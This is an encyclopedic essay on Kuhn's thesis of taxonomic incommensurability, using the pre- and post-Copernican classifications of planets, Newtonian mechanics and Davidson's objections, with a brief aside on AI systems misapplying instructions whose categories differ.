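# Taxonomic incommensurability: whether theories whose kind terms cut across each other can be translated

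## What it means for two sets of kinds to cut across each other

Two scientific theories are taxonomically incommensurable when they sort some of the same things into kinds that overlap without one fitting inside the other. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, described this relation in his later work. He held that such theories cannot be translated exactly where their kinds conflict, although one person can learn both and use each correctly. This was his last version of a claim that he first published in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and that philosophers have disputed ever since.

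Kuhn's later claim of incommensurability concerns translation, and it still allows scientists to compare the theories. Many of his early readers misread "incommensurable" as meaning that nobody can compare such theories, so that a choice between them has no rational basis. Kuhn spent decades denying this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* documents.

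### Kinds, extensions and classifications

A kind term is a word for a sort of thing, such as "planet", "dog" or "gold". "Saturn" is not a kind term, because it names a single object. In *The Road Since Structure*, an address to the Philosophy of Science Association, Kuhn (1990) offered a rough grammatical test for kind terms in English: they can take the indefinite article, either by themselves ("a planet") or inside a phrase ("a gold ring"). The test covers artefacts and social kinds as well as natural kinds.

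The extension of a kind term is the set of things to which it applies, which is less than its meaning. In a footnote to *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of his 1962 book, Kuhn quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who supposed that in 1947 the residents of Wilmington who weighed between 175 and 180 pounds were exactly the ones with red hair. The two descriptions would then have the same extension, but nobody would think they meant the same thing. One can also fix an extension without a description, by listing its members. The International Astronomical Union used both methods in 2006, when it defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, and then added a footnote naming the eight planets. In *Moons Are Planets* (2021), Metzger, Grundy and colleagues object that the two methods conflict, since a list closes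 the membership that a set of conditions leaves open.

In the simplest case, a classification puts each thing in a domain into exactly one class. Two classifications of the same things coincide when their classes have the same members, even if the classes have different names. For example, German astronomers used *Nebenplanet* for the same bodies that English astronomers called "secondary planets". One classification refines another when each of its classes lies wholly inside a class of the other. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler refined the class of planets by dividing it into primary planets, which circle only the Sun, and secondary planets, which also circle another planet. Merging Kepler's two classes gives back the original class of planets.

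Cross-cutting is the remaining possibility. Two kinds cross-cut when they share some members while each also has members that the other lacks. If A and B are their extensions, then none of these three sets is empty:

- A ∩ B, the things in both;
- A \ B, the things in A only;
- B \ A, the things in B only.

B includes some members of A but not others, so merging whole classes from A's classification cannot produce B, nor can merging whole classes from B's classification produce A.

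Two classifications can nest in some places and cross-cut in others. In an old popular usage that Metzger and colleagues mention, everything that lived in the water was a fish, including whales, jellyfish and starfish. This kind contains all the fish of modern zoology, so the two kinds of fish nest. But the popular "fish" cross-cuts the zoologist's "mammal", because whales belong to both kinds, cod only to "fish" and cows only to "mammal". Someone translating between the two vocabularies could talk about herring and horses for a long time before having to translate a claim about whales.

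### The planets before and after Copernicus

Kuhn often used the word "planet" as his example. In Claudius Ptolemy's second-century astronomy, the Earth rests at the centre and the heavens turn around it. Johannes de Sacrobosco described the scheme in a thirteenth-century textbook, which Lynn Thorndike translated in 1949 as *The Sphere of Sacrobosco*. The outermost of nine spheres carries all the others round the Earth once a day. Inside it are the sphere of the fixed stars and then seven more, one for each planet. Each planet also moves against the daily turning of the sky. Saturn takes thirty years to complete this motion, Jupiter twelve, the Sun 365 days and six hours, and the Moon 27 days and eight hours.

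Under this classification, the Sun and Saturn are both planets because they wander against the background of the stars. The Earth does not wander, and it is not in the heavens. Sacrobosco put it at the bottom of a separate region, under water, air and fire.

In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus argued that the Earth moves round the Sun. On the usual account, his followers then recognised six planets and classed the Sun as a star and the Moon as a satellite. The last column of the table corrects that account.

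| Body | Ptolemaic astronomers | Copernicans, on the usual account | Copernican astronomers, according to Metzger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | planet | star | star |
| Moon | planet | satellite | planet (secondary) |
| Mercury | planet | planet | planet |
| Venus | planet | planet | planet |
| Earth | not a planet | planet | planet |
| Mars | planet | planet | planet |
| Jupiter | planet | planet | planet |
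| Saturn | planet | planet | planet |

On the usual account, Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers both counted Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn as planets. Only Ptolemaic astronomers also counted the Sun and the Moon, and only Copernicans counted the Earth, so neither group's kind "planet" fits inside the other's. Kuhn said in his 1990 address that the two overlap "without either's containing all the celestial bodies contained in the other".

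The Copernican kind "star" also cross-cuts the Ptolemaic kind "planet". It includes the Sun and the old fixed stars, and only the Sun belongs to both kinds. A body removed from one class has to be placed in another. Kuhn made the general point in 1981, in a passage that Sankey quotes in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993), that moving objects among existing categories always affects more than one of them.

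Metzger and colleagues spent five years reading astronomical literature in Latin, English, French, German and Spanish, and found that, contrary to the usual account, Copernican astronomers went on counting the Moon as a planet until the 1920s. Galileo announced the moons of Jupiter in 1610 as four new planets. The French *Encyclopédie* defined satellites as secondary planets in about 1765, and an American astronomy manual still divided planets into primary and secondary ones in 1870. Copernicans had a reason to keep the Moon among the planets, because Galileo argued that the Earth is a planet partly from its likeness to the Moon, a rocky, opaque body that shines by reflected light. That argument depended on the Moon being a planet too. The idea that moons are not planets arose among the general public in the nineteenth century, before professional astronomers adopted it.

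Metzger and colleagues have a stake in this history, because they want astronomers to count large moons as planets today. Still, the passages they reproduce from Galileo and the later textbooks are hard to read any other way, and they are evidence against one detail of Kuhn's account. In 1962 Kuhn imagined a convert to Copernicanism who looks at the Moon and admits to having once mistaken it for a planet, but the early converts still called the Moon a planet.

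With the Moon back on the Copernican list, the two kinds share six bodies. The Sun belongs only to the Ptolemaic kind, while the Earth and, from 1610, the moons of Jupiter belong only to the Copernican kind. One unshared body on each side is enough to ensure that neither kind contains the other, and historians do not dispute how the two systems classified the Sun and the Earth.

### How "incommensurable" changed its meaning

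The term "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into both. The side and the diagonal of a square have no such unit. Suppose one existed, and it fit *m* times into the side and *n* times into the diagonal. By Pythagoras's theorem, *n*² = 2*m*². Then *n* must be even, say 2*k*, which gives *m*² = 2*k*², so *m* is even too. Halving both numbers gives a smaller pair with the same property, so we could keep halving forever, which is impossible with positive whole numbers.

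We can still compare the two lengths. The diagonal is longer by a factor between 1.41 and 1.42, which can be calculated to more decimal places. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, Irrationality* (Kindi 1994) argues that the Greek terms did not suggest that such magnitudes were incomparable. Kuhn used the same geometry to defend himself in 1976. He wrote that the hypotenuse and side of an isosceles right triangle lack a common unit but can still be compared as precisely as one likes.

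In 1962 Kuhn had used the word much more loosely. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes how one paradigm replaces another. A paradigm is, roughly, an achievement that gives a scientific community its model problems and solutions for a time. Kuhn listed three differences that keep supporters of rival paradigms at cross-purposes. First, they disagree about which problems a theory has to solve: Aristotle's and Descartes's theories explained why bodies attract one another, and many people rejected Newton's because it did not. Second, they relate the same words to one another in different ways. People who called Copernicus mad for saying that the Earth moves were not simply wrong, because part of what they meant by "earth" was something that stays put. Third, they see different things. Where an Aristotelian saw a stone on a chain falling with difficulty, Galileo saw a pendulum. Kuhn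 even said that they work "in different worlds", a phrase that caused him a good deal of trouble.

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher, also used the word in print that year. He used it more narrowly, for changes of meaning alone, but he held that these changes extended further, to the whole vocabulary of the two theories, including observation terms, so that no logical relation held between their predictions.

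Over the next twenty years, Kuhn narrowed his version of incommensurability to differences in language. He came to treat disagreement over standards separately, as a matter of scientists giving different weight to shared values such as accuracy and simplicity. Philosophers now call this "methodological incommensurability". By 1970 he was writing that languages "cut up the world in different ways", with the Sun, the Moon, Mars and the Earth among his examples. At that stage he often wrote as if a change of meaning were enough to prevent translation. Sankey points out that something more is needed. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "cup" and "bowl", every sentence would remain translatable, and where a language lacks a word, a phrase will often do.

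Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, more carefully defined two theories as incommensurable if there is no language, neutral or otherwise, into which both could be translated "without residue or loss". He now called the failure local, because most words that two theories share keep their meaning and only a small cluster of terms, which people can only learn together, cannot be translated. His example was "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies gave off. Students had to learn the word along with that period's senses of "principle" and "element". A historian can explain in modern English what those chemists were talking about. Kuhn called this interpretation, which the paper's abstract treats as both possible and essential, and he thought translation was neither.

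The taxonomic version followed a few years later, and Kuhn dated a series of breakthroughs from 1987. In the 1990 address he said that talk of language in general had been "far too inclusive", and he limited the claim to kind terms. The members of each scientific community share a lexicon, which is a structured set of these terms. Incommensurability is then a failure of translation where two lexicons divide things into conflicting kinds. It arises because, in Kuhn's view, a single lexicon cannot contain kinds that overlap unless one is a species of the other. A person may learn both lexicons and become bilingual, but must always remember which one is in use.

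Sankey and Kuhn disagree about how much of the 1962 idea survives in this. Sankey thinks very little does. Kuhn maintained that, so far as his claim had been about language, he had meant the local form all along. Sankey has the stronger case on scope, since two of the three original strands, standards and perception, have been dropped or moved elsewhere. But the planet example supports Kuhn, because it was there from the start. The chapter with the imaginary convert also discusses the Copernicans who refused to keep calling the Sun a "planet", and Kuhn already described them as changing the word's meaning so that it would continue to draw useful distinctions.

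Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers shared most of their vocabulary and observed the same sky, so it is not obvious why a long enough sentence in one vocabulary could not report any claim made in the other. The first question is whether classifications that cut across each other can be translated, and what would count as a translation. The second is what follows for values, since people use kind terms to state their wishes and rules as well as their theories. Suppose a patron in 1500, who counts the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, leaves money for a medal of every planet. If his executors have become Copernicans by the time they carry out the will, they will strike a medal for the Earth and none for the Sun. An AI system whose categories cut across human ones might misapply a human instruction in the same way. Whether such errors are unavoidable depends on what the executors could have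 done to carry out the will correctly.

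## Kuhn's argument that overlapping kinds cannot be translated

Kuhn's answer was that any such sentence, however long, would leave something out, because a kind term does more than pick out a set of things. Kuhn gave the argument in a few paragraphs of his 1990 address, as part of what he called an "exceedingly brief and dogmatic sketch" of a book he was writing. With the planets as the example, it has six steps:

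1. Speakers know certain words as kind terms. This label is part of what the words mean, and nobody can use them properly without it.
2. Two kind terms in one lexicon may share members only if one names a species of the other. Kuhn called this the no-overlap principle.
3. The Ptolemaic "planet" and the Copernican "planet" are both kind terms. They share members, and neither is a species of the other.
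4. To state a Copernican claim about planets, a Ptolemaic astronomer would have to add the Copernican kind term to the Ptolemaic lexicon.
5. That addition would break the no-overlap principle.
6. So nobody can state the Copernican claim in the Ptolemaic lexicon.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises. How the two groups of astronomers classified celestial bodies is a matter of record, but a critic can still dispute the label, the no-overlap principle, or the assumption that stating the claim requires a new kind term.

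Kuhn's example of such a claim was "planets travel around the sun". A Ptolemaic astronomer, for whom "planets" included the Sun but not the Earth, would understand it to mean that the Sun travels around itself. He would learn nothing about the Earth, whose motion was Copernicus's main claim. Kuhn concluded that this sentence and the Ptolemaic "planets travel around the earth" differ in more than the facts they report.

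Replacing "planet" with a list of bodies loses part of the Copernican claim that planets travel around the Sun. A Ptolemaic astronomer can understand, and deny, that Mercury, Venus, the Earth and so on travel around the Sun. But a list is not a kind term, and the Copernican claim also covers planets that nobody has found yet. It already applied to Uranus when William Herschel discovered it in 1781, although Uranus was not on the list. This is probably the best reason for thinking, with Kuhn, that the label belongs to the meaning of the word. A new word could stand for whatever is of the same sort as the things on the list, which would include Uranus, but it would be a new kind term that overlaps with the old "planet".

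Kuhn also used an everyday example from the linguist John Lyons, arguing that French speakers cannot translate "the cat sat on the mat". They can describe any scene in which the English sentence is true, using *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette*, but no single French sentence fits all of those scenes and no others. *Tapis* covers drawing-room carpets as well as bath mats, while a doormat is a *paillasson*. The example shows how strict Kuhn's standard was, since a translation had to match the original in every situation where the original would be true. It is less convincing as evidence that translation is impossible, because French speakers could string several nouns together or borrow the word "mat" with no obvious problem. Kuhn thought that doing the same would cause problems in the case of the planets.

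### Why overlapping kinds cause trouble

In the address, Kuhn supported the no-overlap principle mostly with examples. He said that no dog is also a cat and no gold ring is also a silver ring. The principle looks plainly false as a rule for all kind terms, since "dog" and "pet" overlap and neither kind contains the other. Kuhn later restricted it to contrast sets, which are groups of terms that people learn together as alternatives, such as "duck", "goose" and "swan".

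In 1993, Kuhn defended the principle with an argument about prediction. Kind terms are projectible, meaning that the members people have observed are a good guide to the rest. A child who has learned "duck" from a few ducks has also learned what to expect of the next one. If one creature belonged to two kinds in the same contrast set, people would have two sets of expectations about it, and these could conflict.

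The platypus came close to being such a creature. It is a furry, warm-blooded animal with a duck's bill that lays eggs and suckles its young. In the *Editor's Introduction* to Kuhn's last writings, Mladenović (2022) recalls that eighteenth-century naturalists could not tell whether it was a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a hoax. A naturalist who knew only that it gave milk would have expected live birth, and one who knew only that it laid eggs would have expected no milk. Kuhn held that speakers in this position have to redesign part of the taxonomy rather than just add a word. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, published in the same year as the address, he wrote that people end up counting the platypus as a mammal, "but to be a mammal is not what it was before".

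The severity of the conflict depends on how strict the expectations are. Kuhn distinguished "normic" generalizations from "nomic" ones. Mayoral (2024) explains in *Thomas S. Kuhn* that normic generalizations "admit exceptions" and nomic ones do not. Most of what people know about ducks and mammals is normic, so a naturalist could have kept the old kinds and called the platypus an odd mammal without contradiction.

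It would be harder to treat the planets that way. An astronomer who used both senses of "planet" as working kind terms would expect Mars to circle the Earth, as a planet in Ptolemy's sense, and to circle the Sun, as a planet in Copernicus's sense. The same would be true of Venus, Jupiter and every other body that the two kinds share. The planets are a much better case for Kuhn than the platypus because the conflict affects typical members of the kinds rather than a stray exception.

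### Why the terms come in clusters

Kuhn thought that defining a term like "planet" in a footnote would rarely work, because people learn such terms in groups, and far more from examples than from definitions. A footnote might be enough if "planet" were the only word affected. Kuhn's fullest illustration is the vocabulary of Newton's mechanics.

Physics students start with words for bodies, places and times, and enough mathematics to describe velocity and acceleration. According to Kuhn, they can learn "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newton's senses only together, and only along with his theory. Their teachers show or describe situations and make statements about them, and some of those statements are laws of nature.

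A student learning the word "force" is shown examples such as muscular effort, a stretched spring and a heavy body, and then has to learn which motions require a force. Children and Aristotelians think that a thrown stone requires one, but a falling stone, a spinning top and a turning flywheel do not. Newtonians think that all four do. For them, the only force-free motion is in a straight line at constant speed, which nobody can demonstrate directly except in interplanetary space. Kuhn remembered a lecturer who slid a block of ice across a sheet of glass to illustrate it. Most students instead learn the idea from Newton's first law, which states that a body with no external force on it keeps moving in this way, and they could hardly learn the word "force" without some such statement.

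The older and Newtonian classes of forced motion cross-cut each other, much as the two classes of planets do. The thrown stone belongs to both, but the turning flywheel belongs only to the Newtonian class, and uniform motion in a straight line belongs only to the older one. Kuhn remarked that physicists could not move circular motion into the forced class without moving uniform straight-line motion out of it.

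Next the student has to learn to measure. A spring balance gives a number for force, but only to someone who accepts two further laws. One is Hooke's law, that the pull of a spring is proportional to its stretch. The other is Newton's third law, by which the weight pulls on the spring exactly as hard as the spring pulls on the weight. From there Kuhn described two main routes to "mass":

- A teacher may state the second law, *F* = *ma*, as a description of how bodies move. The student then uses it to measure mass, as *m* = *F*/*a*. A body whirling in a circle of radius *r* at speed *v* has an acceleration of *v*²/*r*, so if a spring holds it in its circle with force *F*, its mass is *Fr*/*v*². With masses in hand, the student can discover by observation that any two bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses.
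- A teacher may instead start from gravity, and state that all bodies attract each other in proportion to their masses. The student measures mass by that attraction. The whirling apparatus then has a different use, which is to find out how force, mass and acceleration are related, and the second law is the discovery.

The student also learns by either route that weight is a relation between bodies. A spring balance gives a lower reading for the same object on the Moon than on Earth, while a pan balance, which compares masses, gives the same reading in both places.

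So one student has the second law built into the vocabulary and the law of gravity as a finding, and the other has the reverse. Kuhn did not quite want to call the built-in laws true by definition, because nobody could have formulated them without experience of nature. He thought "synthetic a priori" came closer, Kant's term for truths about the world that we do not learn from particular observations. The difference between the students ordinarily goes unnoticed, because they apply the words to the same things. Kuhn compared them to people whose maps of the United States use different coordinates, so that they give different numbers for Chicago but locate the same city.

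The difference matters when a prediction fails. Kuhn imagined a discrepancy in the motion of the lunar perigee, the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth. Physicists who had learned "mass" through the second law could try altering the law of gravity, but their language would commit them to the second law. Those who had learned it through the law of gravity could try altering only the second law. Neither group could give up both laws and keep using the word, because they would have no way to determine what counted as mass. They would need a new vocabulary, which physicists eventually got from Einstein. Kuhn held that Einstein's equations only look like revised versions of Newton's, since some of the symbols now apply to different things.

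Kuhn admitted that he was simplifying. Real students learn by several routes at once, and there are others, such as measuring mass by timing a weight as it bobs up and down on a spring. Physicists can therefore correct one law while the others keep the vocabulary steady. Kuhn thought there was no yes-or-no answer to whether they could correct two or three, and compared the question to asking whether one could play chess without the queen. The concession is sensible, but it has a drawback. If the difference between changing a theory and changing a language is a matter of degree, then so is the difference between a claim that Newtonians would call false and one that they could not make at all.

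Still, the example is good evidence that nobody can translate one of these words by itself. Someone explaining Newton's "mass" to an Aristotelian must also explain "force", and will end up teaching some physics. Kuhn used the same point against philosophers who hold that "water" has always referred to H₂O, whatever people believed about it.

### Learning a lexicon without translating it

Teaching of that sort often succeeds, and Kuhn never denied it. He agreed that with enough effort and imagination a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another. But he thought philosophers had concluded too quickly that whatever people can learn to understand, they can also translate, which is a separate claim and needs its own argument.

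Kuhn used "translation" for a nearly mechanical procedure, stricter than what professional translators do. It follows a manual that gives, for each string of words in one language and each context, a string in the other that can replace it without making a true statement false. The idea comes from W. V. Quine, an American philosopher who imagined a linguist compiling such a manual for an unknown language by watching its speakers. Quine argued that many conflicting manuals would fit everything the speakers do. Kuhn replied that most of Quine's arguments would show equally well that often no manual fits. He also thought Quine had misdescribed the linguist, who is really learning the language and may well become fluent without being able to translate it.

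Children learn "duck" without translating it from anything. A historian who reads Aristotle, Volta or Planck for long enough can learn their terms in a similar way, by working out how each writer used them, even if modern English has no equivalents. Kuhn wrote that lexical structures "must overlap in major ways" for anyone who knows one to learn the other.

The historian becomes bilingual, and Kuhn warned that the bilingual "must always remember within which community discourse is occurring", because the same words can make different statements in different communities. Ptolemaic astronomers took it for granted that "the Earth is not a planet", but a Copernican would call the same sentence a mistake. Strong evidence for a statement in one lexicon need not be evidence for the identically worded statement in the other.

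Kuhn also made room for this in his account of truth. He held that the lexicon determines whether a statement is a candidate for truth or falsity, and that the normal rules of evidence apply only once it is. He sometimes put this in terms of possible worlds, the different ways things might have been. People who have a lexicon can describe a certain range of such worlds, and as scientists they try to find out which of them is actual. People with another lexicon can describe a range that is largely but never entirely the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an account of incommensurability in terms of ineffability, on which scientists could make and understand certain statements only after someone had introduced a particular theory.

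On this view, an astronomer with only the Ptolemaic lexicon could not formulate the Copernican generalization about planets as a kind, and so could neither accept nor reject it. Both sides could still state and dispute the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because the restriction applies only to kind terms, and "the Earth" and "the Sun" are names of single bodies. This makes the view less implausible, given how long people argued over Copernicus. It also makes Kuhn's conclusion much narrower than the phrase "different worlds" suggests.

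Kuhn allowed that historians put both sets of terms into one larger language, for themselves and for their readers. He called the result an enriched lexicon and thought it peculiar, because its users have to keep the added terms apart and save them for special purposes such as history. He compared it to a colour vocabulary that contains "grue", a word that Nelson Goodman coined. Suppose a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But someone who generalizes with "green" expects emeralds first examined in 2101 to be green, while someone who generalizes with "grue" expects them to be blue. We can discuss both words but use only one of them to predict, and Kuhn thought the historian's added terms are in the same position as "grue".

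In a note, Kuhn admitted that the comparison is incomplete, because people can translate between the two colour vocabularies. A thing is green if people first examine it before 2100 and it is grue, or if they do not and it is bleen. Yet "green" and "grue" cross-cut. The emeralds in today's museums are both, while grass that sprouts in 2101 will be only green and cornflowers that open that year will be only grue. So Kuhn accepted that one pair of cross-cutting terms is translatable. He explained that "grue" and "bleen" leave the structure of the colour vocabulary unchanged, with each new word taking the place of an old one. Overlap alone therefore does not prevent translation. For translation to fail, the terms must also be related to one another differently in the two vocabularies.

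The planets seem to meet that further condition, since Copernicans rearranged the heavens and did not just rename the old categories. But if an artificial definition will do for "green", it is unclear why, on the usual account, "the Earth, or any Ptolemaic planet except the Sun and the Moon" will not do for the Copernican "planet". Kuhn could hardly object that this phrase is not a kind term, because the definition of "green" by way of "grue" is not one either. A better objection is that the definition of "planet" works only for bodies already known in 1543, and so leaves out Uranus, whereas the definition of "green" is exact for anything that could ever turn up. Kuhn's principle does not settle whether a cleverer definition of "planet" could meet that higher standard.

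### Scientific specialties as species

In the address, Kuhn argued that what happens between lexicons from different centuries also happens between the lexicons of scientific specialties that exist at the same time. He had compared the growth of science to evolution since 1962, and for years he thought of a revolution as something like a mutation. By 1990 he thought speciation, the splitting of one species into two, was a better parallel.

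Kuhn observed that there are usually more fields after a revolution than before it. Some branch off from a parent field, as specialties have repeatedly done from philosophy and medicine. Others form between two existing fields, as physical chemistry and molecular biology did. People tend to greet a field of the second kind as a reunification of the sciences, but over time it acquires its own journals, professional society and often university departments. It also acquires its own lexicon, which differs in places from those of its neighbours. Kuhn held that no common language can express the entire content of any two fields.

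A new species lasts because its members breed only with one another. In Kuhn's analogy, a community of specialists corresponds to the breeding population, and discussion among them corresponds to breeding. Their shared lexicon makes the discussion possible but limits it to insiders. Marcum (2015), in *The evolving notion and role of Kuhn's incommensurability thesis*, observes that this gave incommensurability a new role in supporting a notion of progress as the proliferation of specialties. Kuhn came to this view "with much reluctance". He saw specialization as a drawback that had to be accepted to gain more powerful intellectual tools, and he warned that an energetic pursuit of unity might put the growth of knowledge at risk.

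The analogy also changed his picture of revolutions. Biologists can identify a speciation only some time afterwards, and even then they cannot date it. Mladenović reports that Kuhn came to think the same of scientific revolutions. Scientists in a dispute have had the same training and recognise the same difficulties, so they can always understand each other. Incommensurability builds up gradually and is large only for a historian looking back from a distance. This is much more believable than his 1962 account, in which rivals often talk past one another. It also means that few working scientists will face a serious failure of translation with their immediate rivals.

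Kuhn's evidence about specialties that exist at the same time is thin. He named several fields in the address but gave no pair of kind terms from them that overlap in the forbidden way. Separate journals and departments are poor evidence of separate lexicons, since they would multiply anyway once there was too much for one person to read. Mladenović suggests that communities divided by incommensurability can understand each other's projects but cannot carry them out together. This is hard to reconcile with fields like molecular biology, which grew up where two older specialties met.

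### What the unfinished book adds

Kuhn died in 1996 before finishing the book. He had planned nine chapters and drafted five and part of a sixth. He left only sparse notes for the last three, which were to deal with meaning, truth and reality. The drafts appeared in 2022 in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn*, which Mladenović edited.

She thinks readers of Kuhn's published papers will be surprised by how much psychology the drafts contain. He wanted a theory of meaning that fitted psychologists' findings about how people acquire concepts. From experiments with infants, he concluded that people are born with structures for tracking and sorting objects, and that all later learning of kinds builds on them. Other research suggested to him that people recognise a duck by its likeness to ducks and its difference from geese, without knowing any feature that all ducks share. If that is right,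 it supports his claim about clusters, because a speaker who has no definition of "duck" cannot give one to a translator. The psychology gives less support to the no-overlap principle, because the way infants sort what they see is weak evidence about which kinds a trained astronomer can keep in mind at once.

The drafts also distinguish natural kinds from artefactual kinds. People sort things into natural kinds, such as ducks and swans, by observed likeness, and the no-overlap principle holds for these kinds. They sort things into artefactual kinds, such as tools, by function. Kuhn also counted some things that nobody can observe as artefactual, including money and goodness. People learn about these through their connections with other such concepts in a shared practice.

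Kuhn called terms such as "mass" and "force" singletons. Unlike "swan", which a child learns as an alternative to "duck", a singleton belongs to no contrast set and has no place on a tree of species and genera. Students learn it together with other singletons and one or more laws, as in the Newtonian example. Kuhn had not decided how to describe these terms. Mladenović discusses them under artefactual kinds, while Elia, in *Thomas Kuhn*, a review of the volume, reports that Kuhn put them in neither group. More seriously, Kuhn sometimes wrote that the no-overlap principle governs singletons too, but Mladenović found passages in his notes where he seems to doubt that it governs all of them.

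This doubt is central to his case. Mladenović describes singletons as the main points at which the lexicons of distant scientific periods differ, since physics and other mature sciences rely on them more and more. If the no-overlap principle does not govern singletons, the argument of the 1990 address does not apply to Newton's "mass" and Einstein's, which in any case do not name two partly overlapping classes of bodies. Kuhn would have to rely instead on the argument from learning, in which physicists cannot state the new claims in the old vocabulary because they learned that vocabulary from laws that the new theory changes. That may be a good argument, but it does not involve overlap. The argument from overlap is strongest for kinds with countable members, such as planets and animals.

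Elia's main complaint is that the book still lacks a way to translate concepts from one theory to another without losing their original meaning. He grants that Aristotle's void is not the modern vacuum, "but surely it corresponds with something from modern science". Kuhn would have said that no such method exists where the kinds conflict. But Elia has a point about correspondence, because Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers could point to the same light in the sky and agree that it was Mars.

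## The reply that rival theories share their reference or a common language

Two well-known objections to Kuhn start from what rival theories share. Some philosophers argue that anyone who can explain the Ptolemaic "planet" in modern English has in effect translated it. Others think that even if translation fails, two theories can contradict each other as long as their terms refer to some of the same things.

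### Describing in English what English cannot express

The American philosopher Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that people can have different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for organising experience. He proposed that people share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other, so schemes could differ only where translation fails. He pointed out that writers who report such failures describe them in ordinary English. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought Hopi was too alien to "calibrate" with English, yet he explained Hopi sentences to English readers. Kuhn, in Davidson's view, was "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", and he used post-revolutionary language to say it.

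Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, made much the same charge in 1981. Sankey, in *Incommensurability*, presents the charge as a paradox. A historian has to understand an old term to recognise that no modern term translates it, but a historian who understands it should be able to say in modern language what it means.

Davidson did not think the remark about English was enough, and he argued at greater length that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense. To call some creatures' noises an untranslatable language, we would need a way to tell that they are a language without translating them. Philosophers had suggested that a language organises the world, or that it fits the evidence. Davidson thought neither test would work. One can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself, so if we can say what a foreign language organises, we must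 already have words for the things it organises. A theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme that passed the second test would be a set of sentences that are mostly true and that we cannot translate.

He rejected this too, because he thought that we understand what truth is for a foreign language only through translation. He relied on the Polish logician Alfred Tarski's condition that a theory of truth for German, written in English, must imply, for example, that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The last three words translate the German sentence, and without a translation we could not complete the statement. This step is open to doubt. If sailors steer by charts that nobody else can read and always reach harbour, an onlooker has good reason to think the charts are mostly right without knowing what any mark on them means.

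The argument is about total failure of translation, which Kuhn did not claim. By the 1980s he held only that small clusters of terms resist translation, and Davidson had already allowed for that, writing that one language may contain simple predicates whose extensions no predicate of another language matches. We can make sense of such a breakdown when it is "local enough", because we can translate most of what surrounds it and both languages pick out the same objects. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers meet this condition, since both had names for the Sun, Mars and the Earth. Davidson had come close, in passing, to describing taxonomic incommensurability seventeen years before Kuhn's address.

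Davidson also made an argument about partial failure of translation. Suppose you and a friend see a ketch sail by, and your friend admires the "yawl". (Both have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place.) Your friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You decide by asking which reading makes better sense of your friend's beliefs. Davidson called this policy charity. He thought interpreters have to follow it, since they cannot find out what people mean without assuming that most of what those people believe is true. He concluded that there is no clear line between having different opinions and having different concepts, and that no general principle could force us to say that strangers differ from us in the first way rather than the second.

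That may be so for a single remark, but Ptolemaic astronomers used "planet" for centuries for the bodies they saw wandering against the stars. They counted the Sun as a planet and the Earth as something else, which was wrong if they meant what Copernicans meant by the word, but right if they meant a wandering light in the sky. Davidson's principle of charity supports the second reading, so his own method leads to Kuhn's starting point, that the word had two senses.

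Kuhn answered the remark about English by distinguishing between translating a language and learning it. In a passage that McDowell quotes in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Kuhn held that a translator works in an existing language and leaves its meanings unchanged. A historian of chemistry, by contrast, teaches readers new words and relies on them in later chapters.

This is a good answer where the teaching takes a whole book. It is weaker for "planet", because an English speaker can roughly give the Ptolemaic sense in a phrase such as "body that wanders against the fixed stars". Kuhn would have said that the phrase is not a kind term and so is not a translation. The two sides then agree about what English speakers can describe and differ only over how much a translation has to preserve.

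Davidson has a better case against another part of Kuhn's view. His broader target was the division between a conceptual scheme and the neutral content it organises. Oprea (2025), in *On the origins of the idea of a conceptual scheme*, finds that Davidson was never explicit about what he was criticising. Davidson called the idea a dogma of empiricism but associated it mainly with Kuhn and Feyerabend, who were well-known opponents of empiricism.

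The charge fits Kuhn. In the 1990 address he said that a lexical taxonomy might better be called a conceptual scheme, alluding to Davidson's title. He added that something permanent must underlie all the changes of scheme, and that it is "ineffable, undescribable, undiscussible". Sankey observes that Kuhn nevertheless said quite a lot about it. The argument about planets doesn't need any such thing, because the astronomers classified the Sun and the Earth differently, and anyone can describe those.

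### The argument from reference

Other critics do not dispute the claim about translation. In 1967 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that a term's sense (roughly, the concept it expresses) can change without changing its reference (the thing or things it picks out). "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. If one astronomer says that the morning star has an atmosphere and another says that the evening star has none, they contradict each other even though they use different concepts. So scientists can change what their terms mean and still compare their claims with earlier ones.

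Kuhn and Feyerabend both replied that the reference had also changed in the cases they cared about, as it did with "planet". How often that happens depends on what determines a word's reference. On the older view, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. When scientists adopt a new theory of heat or electricity, they change the descriptions, and if nothing fits both the old and new descriptions, the reference changes too.

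Putnam and Saul Kripke, an American logician, put forward a different view, the causal theory of reference. Someone names a thing, usually by pointing at it, and other people pass the name on. Later speakers refer to that thing because a chain of use connects them to the naming, even if most of what they believe about it is false. Kripke and Putnam extended this from personal names to natural kinds. The first users of "gold" attached the word to some samples, and from then on it applied to anything of the same kind. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, and on this theory the word referred to that element long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. A revolution in chemistry would then change people's beliefs about gold but not what the word refers to.

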